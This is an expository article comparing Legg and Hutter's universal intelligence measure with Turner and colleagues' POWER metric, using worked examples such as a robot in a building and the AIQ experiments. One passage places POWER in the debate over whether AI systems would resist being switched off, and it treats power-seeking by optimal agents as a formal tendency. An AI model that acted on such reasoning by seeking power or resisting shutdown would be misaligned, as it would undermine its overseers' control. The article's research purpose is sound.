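# Averaging over reward functions or over environments: POWER, attainable utility and universal intelligence compared

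## Agents, environments, rewards and the two ways of averaging

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that act, observe the results and receive rewards. An agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or, in the mathematics, any rule for choosing actions. Researchers have used this framework to measure the loose idea of generality over goals in two ways. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) scores a position in a single environment by the reward that the best behaviour could obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. The first score is called universal intelligence and the second is called POWER. A quantity closely related to POWER, attainable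 utility, is the value an agent could obtain for a particular goal from its current position, whether or not it pursues that goal.

Both scores are averages of a quantity called value. How similar the scores are depends on what goes into value. A small example is enough to show its components.

### A robot in a building

A robot stands in the hall of a building. The left door leads to a laboratory, the right door to an office, and stairs lead down to a basement. At each step the robot can stay put or move, and it can return to the hall from either room. It cannot climb stairs, so once in the basement it remains there.

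These facts are the *dynamics*, which describe how the world responds to actions. They leave out what anyone wants from the robot. Turner and colleagues call the states, actions and dynamics together a "rewardless" Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the term "reward-free" for much the same object.

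A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action from what it has seen so far. "Take the left door, then stay" is a policy. "Try each room in turn and stop where a reward arrives" is also a policy, one that requires memory. Legg and Hutter let a policy depend on the whole history and on chance, while Turner and colleagues use policies that depend only on the current state.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and so defines a goal. Suppose it gives 1 to the laboratory and 0 to everywhere else. A robot that goes to the laboratory and stays there collects 1 at every step forever, so the sum of its rewards is infinite. The usual remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts in the hall and goes straight to the laboratory has a discounted total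 of $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$.

That 9 is the *achieved value* of the policy, the total expected reward it obtains. A robot that shuttles between hall and laboratory has an achieved value of only about 4.7. The *optimal value* is what the best policy for the given reward function would obtain, and here it is also 9, since no robot can reach the laboratory sooner or spend more time in it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, proves that with finitely many states and actions there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises. Memory and randomisation therefore add nothing once the dynamics and the reward function are known, though they can matter a good deal when the agent does not know its goal.

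*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation of the discount factor, in which the agent has a fixed chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step of permanently entering a "death" state that gives no reward. Under either interpretation, $\gamma$ determines how much the distant future counts. In Legg and Hutter's example, where $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away, so the agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. They found a fixed horizon unacceptable for a universal measure because some tasks will always need a longer one, as when planning five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

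The choice can also reverse a ranking. In another of their examples, one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle from the start, while a second explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by dropping the discount factor and admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. A laboratory that gave a reward of ½ for the first step spent in it, ¼ for the second and so on would qualify. The preference for sooner or later rewards is then built into each environment.

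### Who issues the reward

So far the reward function has been an outside observer's description of the goal, which the robot need never see. Legg and Hutter wanted to test one agent on many goals, so the agent had to be able to find out which goal it faced. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language. They therefore used the method of animal trainers. At each step the agent receives a *reward signal*, a number that is part of what it perceives, alongside its observation of the world.

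The word "environment" therefore covers more in Legg and Hutter's paper than in work on POWER. In their Two Coins Game, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The formula for this environment gives the joint probability of the toss and the payment, and the goal is, in their words, "implicitly defined by the environment". Turner and colleagues use "environment" for the dynamics alone. They would count the robot's building as the same environment whether the reward is in the laboratory or the office, while Legg and Hutter would count two different environments.

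Other papers also use the term "reward" in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats reward as a function that represents the agent's preferences over actions and observations, and notes that this differs from the standard textbook picture, in which the environment sends reward as a signal. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that some texts treat the reward function and the reward signal as identical, while in others the signal carries only limited and possibly distorted information about the true reward function. The comparison here does not involve distorted signals, but it does depend on whether the agent receives a signal at all.

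### Value depends on three things

Once the goal is separated from the dynamics, value is a function of three arguments, $V(\pi, T, R)$: the policy $\pi$, the dynamics $T$ and the reward function $R$. (Value also depends on the starting state and the discount factor, which the notation omits.) Turner and colleagues split this function into the reward function and a list of discounted visit counts, which depends on the policy and dynamics but not on the goal. If the robot follows "left door, then stay", and later visits are discounted as before, the count is 1 for the hall, 9 for the laboratory and 0 for the other two rooms. The value is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that place. A reward of 1 in the laboratory alone therefore gives a value of 9, and the same reward in the office alone gives 0.

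Legg and Hutter's notation has only two arguments, policy and environment, because their environment already contains the reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) separates the two for AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. It replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to a whole history of interaction, and indexes value separately by policy, environment and utility function. The agent's perceptions then need not include a reward.

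To get a single score, one must hold each argument fixed, average over it or take the maximum over it. The table applies these choices to the robot, with a second building where the left and right doors are swapped. The "search" policy tries the left door, then the right door, then the stairs, and stays wherever it receives a reward.

| Building | Room that pays | "Left door, then stay" | "Search" | Best policy, from the hall | Best policy, from the basement |
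|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Laboratory | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Original | Office | 0 | 7.3 | 9 | 0 |
| Original | Basement | 0 | 5.9 | 9 | 10 |
| Doors swapped | Laboratory | 0 | 7.3 | 9 | 0 |
| Doors swapped | Office | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Doors swapped | Basement | 0 | 5.9 | 9 | 10 |

Legg and Hutter's scheme averages one policy's scores down a whole column, since each of the six rows is an environment in their sense. With equal weights, "left door, then stay" averages 3, while "search" averages about 7.4 because it uses the reward signal. No single policy can score 9 in every row, because nothing in the hall distinguishes the rows yet and the first move has to be the same in all of them.

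Turner and colleagues' scheme fixes the building, say the original one, and averages over its three reward functions, using the best policy for each. The hall then scores 9 and the basement about 3.3. (POWER is a normalised version of this average.) The calculation doesn't involve any particular robot. The basement scores low because it has no way out, and a cleverer robot would do no better there.

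The order of maximizing and averaging makes a large difference. Turner and colleagues take the maximum for each reward function separately, then average the results. Suppose instead that we average over the three goals first, then choose a single policy for the robot that depends only on its current room. The hall's score drops from 9 to 3, because each step spent in a room serves only one of the three goals.

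### What "dual" means here

The two schemes are roughly duals, in the informal sense that they exchange what stays fixed and what varies. One fixes the agent and varies the environment, and the other fixes the environment and varies the goal. No theorem converts one score into the other. The exchange is also only approximate, since the table shows that the goal varies along with the building in Legg and Hutter's column, and that an ideal robot replaces the actual one in the columns for Turner and colleagues.

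The word "dual" has two technical uses in related work. Rawat explains that the linear program for a decision process searches over value functions, while its dual searches over discounted visits to states and actions, and that both have the same optimum. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) use "dual" for an agent or environment in which every reward has changed sign, and they prove that a dual agent in a dual environment obtains the negative of the original value.

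### Why some environments must count for more

Six rows can each have a weight of one sixth. Legg and Hutter's set of environments is an infinite list, so its entries cannot all have the same weight. If that weight were positive, the total would be infinite, and if it were zero, the total would be zero. The weights therefore have to be unequal and shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

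Some infinite sets have a uniform distribution. Infinitely many reward functions give each of the robot's four locations a number between 0 and 1, but they form a continuum, like the points of a box, so there is a uniform distribution over them. Turner and colleagues use that distribution in their examples.

The environments can be listed because Legg and Hutter admit only *computable* ones, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. Without this restriction, the set would include environments with no finite description, and most of its members would have little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance. A fair coin is allowed because a very short program can calculate the odds, even though no program can predict the tosses.

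Legg and Hutter used Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, to decide how to weight environments. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but hardly anyone proposes it. An agent in an unknown environment faces the same problem on a larger scale, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure on which agents would, on average, score higher for preferring simple explanations.

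They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. An irregular string of the same length generally has no description much shorter than itself. In Alexander and Hutter's version of the definition, the program for an environment must take any history of interaction and return the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter give an environment of complexity $K$ the weight $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The robot's building needs only a short program. If its doors changed places from day to day according to a list of a thousand coin tosses, the program would normally have to contain the list, and the weight would fall by a factor of roughly $2^{1000}$. The sum stays finite because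 no program the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, and for any such collection of programs the numbers $2^{-\text{length}}$ add up to at most 1.

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so anyone who uses it has to approximate. Its value also depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator precedes it, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length, for any object. Legg and Hutter expect that length to be small for reasonable machines. But complexity appears in the exponent of the weight, so even a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

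A complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one. Legg and Hutter weight environments by how hard they are to describe, because Occam's razor applies to the agent's hypotheses about the world, not to the plans that would succeed in it. For example, a large, intricate building in which every room gives the full reward has high Kolmogorov complexity, but any robot performs perfectly there.

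## Universal intelligence: one agent scored across all environments

Legg and Hutter began by comparing definitions of intelligence from psychologists such as Alfred Binet and David Wechsler to find what they had in common. Most describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, and most imply an objective at which the individual can succeed or fail. They also stress learning and adaptation, which would be unnecessary if the individual already knew its surroundings completely. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

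The words "wide range" exclude specialists. If the rules of chess changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until its engineers reworked it. The definition also doesn't list abilities, such as reasoning or language. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, so they look only at behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept the awkward consequence that such a machine would be intelligent if it did well across a wide range of environments.

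### How the agent learns its goal

An agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but Legg and Hutter point out that nobody could observe its intelligence. A test therefore has to give the agent a goal. Legg and Hutter use a reward signal, which indicates only how good the agent's current situation is, because a built-in goal or a spoken instruction would not suit a measure for all machines. Spoken instructions don't work even with a dog or a cat.

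They add that the agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, because it always tries to get as much reward as possible, but flexible in a broad sense, because anything can trigger the reward. For example, a dog in training may only want treats, but the trainer decides whether it has to roll over or fetch a stick to get them.

This method has a drawback that researchers who test animals already knew about. An agent may score badly because it was unable to do the task or because it never found out what the task was, and the score alone does not show which. The method also assumes that the agent cares about the reward. *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), compares an unmotivated agent to a child who rushes through an IQ test to go outside and play. The tester would have to find a suitable bribe before the result meant anything. An agent that skilfully pursued some other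 goal and ignored its rewards would generally get a low score.

Some critics object that an agent is not intelligent if it cannot choose its own goals. Legg replies that people may not choose their most basic goals either. Someone can decide to become a scientist or a rock star, but a biological drive for status may lie behind both choices. He admits that this explanation is controversial. He thinks it is probably good that people set the main objective for machines.

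Another objection is that the physical universe does not provide rewards. In humans the equivalent, such as the pain of touching something hot, arises inside the body. Legg and Hutter agree that reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the world, but they could not leave that interpretation to the agent, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever. They say that a more accurate model would consist of an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that monitors the environment and issues rewards. They merged the goal system into the environment because this was sufficient for their purposes, so "environment" in the rest of this section means the dynamics together with the rule that issues rewards.

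### A goal inside an environment: the Two Coins Game

The Two Coins Game is an example of such an environment. A player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess (0, 1 or 2) is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. For fair coins, the environment consists of the following probabilities.

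| Guess | No heads | One head | Two heads | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¼, pays $1 | ½, pays nothing | ¼, pays nothing | $0.25 |
| 1 | ¼, pays nothing | ½, pays $1 | ¼, pays nothing | $0.50 |
| 2 | ¼, pays nothing | ½, pays nothing | ¼, pays $1 | $0.25 |

The table defines the goal of guessing correctly only through which cells pay. If the game paid for wrong guesses instead, the coins would behave as before, but a guess of 0 or 2 would win $0.75 per round on average, and a guess of 1 would still win $0.50. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the changed game is a different environment, and an agent could discover the difference only from its rewards.

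The coins might also be biased. If each lands heads with probability $p$, a guess of 2 wins with probability $p^2$ and a guess of 1 with probability $2p(1-p)$, so 2 becomes the better guess once $p$ exceeds two thirds. With $p = 0.8$, a guess of 2 wins 64% of the time and a guess of 1 only 32%. "Always guess 1" is the best policy for fair coins, but an agent that counts the heads and adapts its guesses will do better over a range of biases.

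Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, but the game as it stands can pay a dollar in every round forever. Their own examples meet this condition by paying $2^{-k}$ in round $k$, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1. With payments of that size, "always guess 1" has an achieved value of ½ for fair coins, "always guess 0" has ¼, and guessing at random has ⅓.

These payments leave little time for learning, because the first three rounds offer seven eighths of the possible reward. But other environments use the same coins and pay nothing for the first thousand rounds, so an agent can study the coins before any money is at stake. Legg argues that the measure in effect includes every possible preference between early and late rewards, because it includes every computable environment that respects the limit.

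### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu), \qquad V(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right] \le 1.$$

The symbol $\Upsilon$ is the Greek capital upsilon. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment $\mu$ does the same for the next observation and reward. The reward in step $i$ is $r_i$. The policy's achieved value, $V(\pi,\mu)$, is its expected total reward in $\mu$ and represents the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal definition.

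The set $E$ stands for the "wide range of environments" and contains every computable environment that respects the limit on total reward. Legg and Hutter consider it the largest reasonable set. They note that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics, at least as a probability distribution. They argue that even if the universe turned out to be uncomputable, an agent that coped with a wide range of computable environments would most likely still function well in it.

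The last term, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, weights the environment $\mu$ by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\mu)$. Since the weights add up to at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, every score lies between 0 and 1. The weight also limits how much any single skill can contribute. If the shortest description of chess and its rewards took 1,000 bits, perfect play could add no more than $2^{-1000}$ to an agent's score.

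Because expected reward is linear, Legg can also interpret the weighted sum of values as the agent's value in a single environment that mixes all the others. The mixture works like a lottery that draws each environment $\mu$ with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and puts the agent in it without saying which one it is. If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability goes to an outcome with no reward. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in this lottery. Each environment has its own rule for rewards, so the draw determines both the agent's goal and the world in which it must pursue it.

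### Why complexity and not difficulty

A complex environment can be easy, so complexity is an unreliable guide for weighting environments by difficulty. Such a weighting would seem natural, and psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations that always gives the maximum reward, so that doing nothing is as good as any other policy. On their account, a problem is difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex, and here the simplest good solution is trivial.

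Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which favors simpler hypotheses whether or not the extra details matter for the agent's goal. Legg compares a simple environment that always gives the maximum reward with a complex one that does the same. Both are equally easy, but an agent that follows the razor should consider the simple one more likely. Such environments cannot affect a comparison between two agents, since each adds the same amount to every agent's score.

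Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why Occam's razor matters so much to them. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" If you answer yes, he gives you the note, and if you answer no, he pockets it. He then moves on to the next note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter do not want to credit that player with intelligence, so they average over many environments and give simple ones the most weight. Sound guesses then succeed overall, even though they sometimes end in disaster.

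Legg does not consider the question completely settled. He writes that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution "may have some merit", and that a similar idea can work well in practice when a program combines predictions from several "experts" and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Such a measure would give a high weight to an environment with intricate scenery and an easy task, whereas $\Upsilon$ gives it a very low one.

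### Which agents score high

The formula gives no exact numbers for real agents, but Legg and Hutter use it to compare some simple ones. An agent that acts at random does poorly because it misses even trivial regularities. A basic learner does better by keeping a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It picks the action with the highest average 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner fails in an environment that gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, because its table doesn't record previous actions. An agent whose table covers the last two steps can learn to alternate.

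An agent sometimes needs to plan ahead as well as look back. In another environment, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there in step $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives no reward, but in the next step the agent slides down and receives $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of that later step. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest. Resting forever gives a total reward of 1/16, while repeatedly climbing and sliding gives 1/3. An agent that plans two steps ahead can find the better policy, so Legg and Hutter rank it above the agents that don't plan.

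Legg and Hutter give plausible arguments for these rankings but do not prove them. An agent with a larger table can represent everything that one with a smaller table can, but it needs more experience to fill the table. The larger table could therefore lower its score where most of the reward comes early.

Legg describes a specialised agent that can learn to predict only two sequences, an endless run of zeros and an endless run of ones. It scores higher than Deep Blue because the programs for those sequences are much shorter than a program for chess. Legg admits that intuition suggests the reverse. He replies that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also recognise a row of zeros. In 2008 he concluded that the field of artificial intelligence had gone backwards by this measure because it had moved from simple general systems to powerful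 narrow ones.

The idealised agent AIXI gets the highest possible score once the limit on total reward replaces its discount factor, because it then maximises the sum that defines $\Upsilon$. Legg calls the measure "in some sense the dual" of AIXI, as both use the same weighted sum. AIXI must use a single policy for all environments, so it cannot play perfectly from the first move in every one. Hutter proved that its performance still converges to the optimum wherever a general agent could achieve this. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in processing input from human senses, and this specialisation may be of little help in an arbitrary environment.

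### Estimating the score by sampling programs

No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real agent, because the sum is infinite and Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it by testing agents on randomly generated programs, and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Their sampling method removes the need to compute any weights. A computer produces random bits until they form a complete program, and each program then serves as an environment. A particular program of 9 bits turns up once in 512 draws on average, and one of 10 bits half as often. Short programs therefore get more weight simply by appearing more often, and the estimate is a plain average over $N$ draws:

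$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V(\pi, p_i),$$

where $\hat V(\pi, p_i)$ is the reward that the agent collects in one trial with program $p_i$. Under this scheme every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, and not just the shortest one, although the shortest adds the most. The saving is large. An earlier test based on Kolmogorov complexity, the C-test, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The price is that Legg and Veness never know the complexity of any environment they use, only the length of one program for it.

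Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that writes a random value. In each cycle the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them, so Legg and Veness discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. About 90% stayed within this limit. They also dropped the limit of 1 on total reward, because they had no practical way to check whether a random program stays within it. Their agents instead played episodes of fixed length without discounting.

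The AIQ test also uses the first bit of each program, which is random like the rest, to decide whether the program's rewards keep their sign or have it reversed. An agent acting at random therefore scores zero on average, which Legg and Veness wanted as a natural baseline. Any agent that ignores its rewards also averages zero, however elaborate its behaviour, because it can expect to lose with one setting of the bit whatever it gains with the other, so an agent has to respond to its rewards to score above zero. (Legg and Veness also ran every program with both settings, but they did that to make their estimates more precise.) $\Upsilon$ has no such zero point, since its rewards are never negative and even a random agent collects some.

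Legg and Veness compared six agents, with 10,000 sampled programs in each test (fewer for MC-AIXI, which was slow to run). For episodes of 100,000 cycles the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it works |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses every action at random; scores zero |
| Freq | Tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-term value of each action after each observation |
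| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q(0) |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulation, as an approximation to AIXI |

They had expected this order. In shorter episodes every learning agent scored lower, and the order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its complex model seems to learn slowly, and their first attempts to fix this failed. This fits the doubt above about larger tables, because a more powerful agent can score lower when it has less time to learn.

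Legg and Veness also tested MC-AIXI with different settings, in episodes of 50,000 cycles. More simulation before each action consistently raised its score. A longer memory helped up to a depth of about 8, after which the scores appeared to level off, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

Almost 40% of the sampled environment programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than 5 were not very interesting. By about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. To spend less time on the trivial ones, they sampled more heavily where scores varied most and corrected for this in the average. This cut the share of programs with 10 symbols or fewer to about 20%.

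It is debatable how much the experiment supports the measure. Legg and Veness say that an experiment cannot show that a test of intelligence is correct, only that the theory behaves as expected when approximated. MC-AIXI's first place is weak evidence because its designers modelled it on the agent that maximises $\Upsilon$ by definition. The more useful finding is that the ranking held under several small changes, such as a different number of tape symbols or a higher limit on computation, although Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine.

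The six agents were all programs, so the experiment does not show how people would score. Legg and Veness mention a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that included people. It used small environments of 3, 6 or 9 states with random transitions, where the rewarding state followed a fixed random path. The human participants did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

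## POWER: optimal value averaged over reward functions in one environment

Unlike Legg and Hutter, who score agents, Turner and colleagues score positions. They start from the dispositional view of power, which treats power as an ability that someone has whether or not they use it. They define it as the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with many different aims. Someone in restraints has little power, and a machine that its owner has switched off has none, because it cannot act.

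A position's value for one goal is a poor measure of its value for other goals. A robot that finds rewards only in the basement loses nothing by going there permanently, but the basement is still a bad place for almost any other goal. Turner and colleagues therefore average over goals, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats as taking an expectation under uncertainty about the rewards.

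Turner and colleagues were responding to a debate about whether future AI systems would resist being switched off, in which the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued that machines never evolved a survival instinct. POWER depends only on the dynamics and a distribution of possible goals, so it can measure what a position is worth to agents without assuming that they have such an instinct or want power. In this section, "environment" means the dynamics alone.

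### Visit distributions

Turner and colleagues call a policy's list of discounted visit counts its *visit distribution*. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, it is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr(\text{state at step } t \mid \pi, s).$$

The entries always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Every policy therefore has the same ten discounted visits to spend, and policies differ only in how they divide them among the states. In this notation, the optimal value for a reward function $R$ is

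$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{F}(s)} \mathbf{f}(\gamma) \cdot \mathbf{r},$$

where $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of visit distributions available from $s$ and $\mathbf{r}$ lists the rewards.

Many visit distributions make no difference to the optimal value. If chocolate and bananas each have a fixed worth, Turner and colleagues point out, taking half of each is never strictly the best choice. For the same reason, a robot in the hall never gains by shuttling between the hall and the laboratory, since it could do at least as well by settling in whichever pays more. Only four visit distributions from the hall are ever strictly best:

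| Policy from the hall | Hall | Laboratory | Office | Basement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left door, then stay | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right door, then stay | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stairs, then stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

A robot in the basement has only one visit distribution, with all ten visits in the basement.

### Average optimal value and its two repairs

The *average optimal value* of a state is its optimal value averaged over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

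$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

Suppose each of the robot's four locations has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. From the hall, the best policy goes straight to the location with the highest reward and stays there. The highest of $n$ such rewards averages $n/(n+1)$, because the chance that all of them fall below $x$ is $x^n$. With four locations, the average is 4/5. The robot first collects the hall's own reward, which averages ½, so the hall's average optimal value is ½ + 9 × 4/5 = 7.7, compared with 10 × ½ = 5 for the basement.

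Turner and colleagues change this quantity in two ways. First, they remove the reward for the starting state, since the agent can't control where it already is. When every state has the same reward distribution, this subtracts the same amount from each state's value and doesn't change how the states rank. Removing it matters when some states have higher average rewards than others. For example, suppose two cells each have a single exit to the same yard, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average optimal values differ by 0.8, although a robot has the same choices from both.

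Second, they rescale the result, because average optimal value grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the hall already has 79.7 and the basement 50, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ they have 799.7 and 500. With both changes, the definition is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Without the starting reward, the remaining steps have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3, \dots$, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The factor in front, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, rescales these weights so that they add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per step from the next step on, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. The hall has a POWER of 0.8 and the basement 0.5.

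Turner and colleagues also write the definition in an equivalent form:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,\pi(s))}\left[(1-\gamma)\,V^{\pi}_R(s',\gamma)\right]\right].$$

The dynamics $T$ determine the next state $s'$, possibly with some randomness. The current state $s$ now affects POWER only through where the agent can go next, so the two cells have equal POWER.

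Turner and colleagues prove that, for any bounded distribution of rewards, a change in $\gamma$ alters POWER by at most a fixed multiple of that change. POWER therefore has limits as $\gamma$ approaches 0 and 1. The first is the expected reward of the best next step. In a world without randomness, the second is the expected reward per step of the best cycle the agent can reach, where staying in one place forever counts as a cycle.

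### Worked values

Turner and colleagues give a small example with rewards uniform between 0 and 1. A dead end has POWER ½, because the agent gets whatever reward that state has. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two other states has POWER ⅔, the average of the higher of two rewards.

A third state is less straightforward. The agent can stay there, or it can visit a second place from which it must come straight back. Let the rewards be $r_1$ at home and $r_2$ in the second place. Staying earns $r_1$ at every step. Going back and forth replaces every other $r_1$ with $r_2$, starting with the next step, and this helps only if $r_2$ is larger. After rescaling, the gain is $(r_2 - r_1)/(1+\gamma)$. Counting zero when $r_2$ is smaller, the difference $r_2 - r_1$ averages 1/6, so

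$$\text{POWER} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6(1+\gamma)} = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}}{1+\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about 0.588. It approaches ⅔ for an agent that cares only about the next step, since the agent can choose either of the two places for that step. For a very patient agent it approaches 7/12, or about 0.583.

The agent can choose between two places in both the second and third examples, but it has less POWER when it cannot stay in one of them. Counting reachable states would miss this difference. Turner and colleagues reject reachability as a measure of control because it does not distinguish states where an agent can stay from states it can only pass through. They have similar objections to standard measures from graph theory, such as the number of exits from a state, which ignores everything after the first step.

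The discount factor can also decide which of two positions has more POWER. In another of their examples, an agent in one position must wait a step and can then settle in any of three places, while an agent in the other can settle in either of two places at once. The first position has POWER ½ + γ/4 and the second has ⅔, so the first is better only when $\gamma$ exceeds ⅔. More generally, if the agent has no choice for the first $\ell$ steps,

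$$\text{POWER}(\text{start}) = (1-\gamma^\ell)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma^\ell\,\text{POWER}(\text{end}).$$

A robot in a one-way corridor, five steps from the hall, has POWER of about 0.68 at $\gamma = 0.9$, compared with 0.8 in the hall.

### How high POWER can be and how much one step can change it

No agent can do better than to receive the highest reward in its world at every step. Proposition 5.4 in the paper turns this into an upper bound:

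$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \le \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{s''} R(s'')\right].$$

A state reaches the bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. The hall meets both conditions, so its POWER of 0.8 is the highest possible in a world with four states and these rewards. When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, POWER can't fall below the average reward, which is ½ here. Turner and colleagues prove that a state has this minimum only if one visit distribution is available from it, so an agent in a state with a POWER of ½ has no influence over where it goes.

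Proposition 5.5 concerns neighbouring states. If the agent can move from $s$ to $s'$ in one step and back again in one step, both with certainty, and rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

$$\left|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\right| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

This is because an agent in the worse state can always move to the better one. It then has the same options one step later, and a single step has a weight of only $1-\gamma$.

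For example, the robot can stay in the laboratory, or it can go to the hall and then on to the office or basement. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the laboratory's POWER is ⅔ + (γ + γ²)/15, which is about 0.781 at $\gamma = 0.9$. This is 0.019 below the hall's POWER, well within the permitted 0.1, and the gap disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. By symmetry, the office has the same POWER as the laboratory.

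The proposition does not apply to the stairs, because the robot can't climb back up. Going down them lowers POWER by 0.3 at every discount factor. So for a patient agent, a large drop in POWER after one step is a sign that the agent cannot simply step back.

### POWER and the probability that an action is optimal

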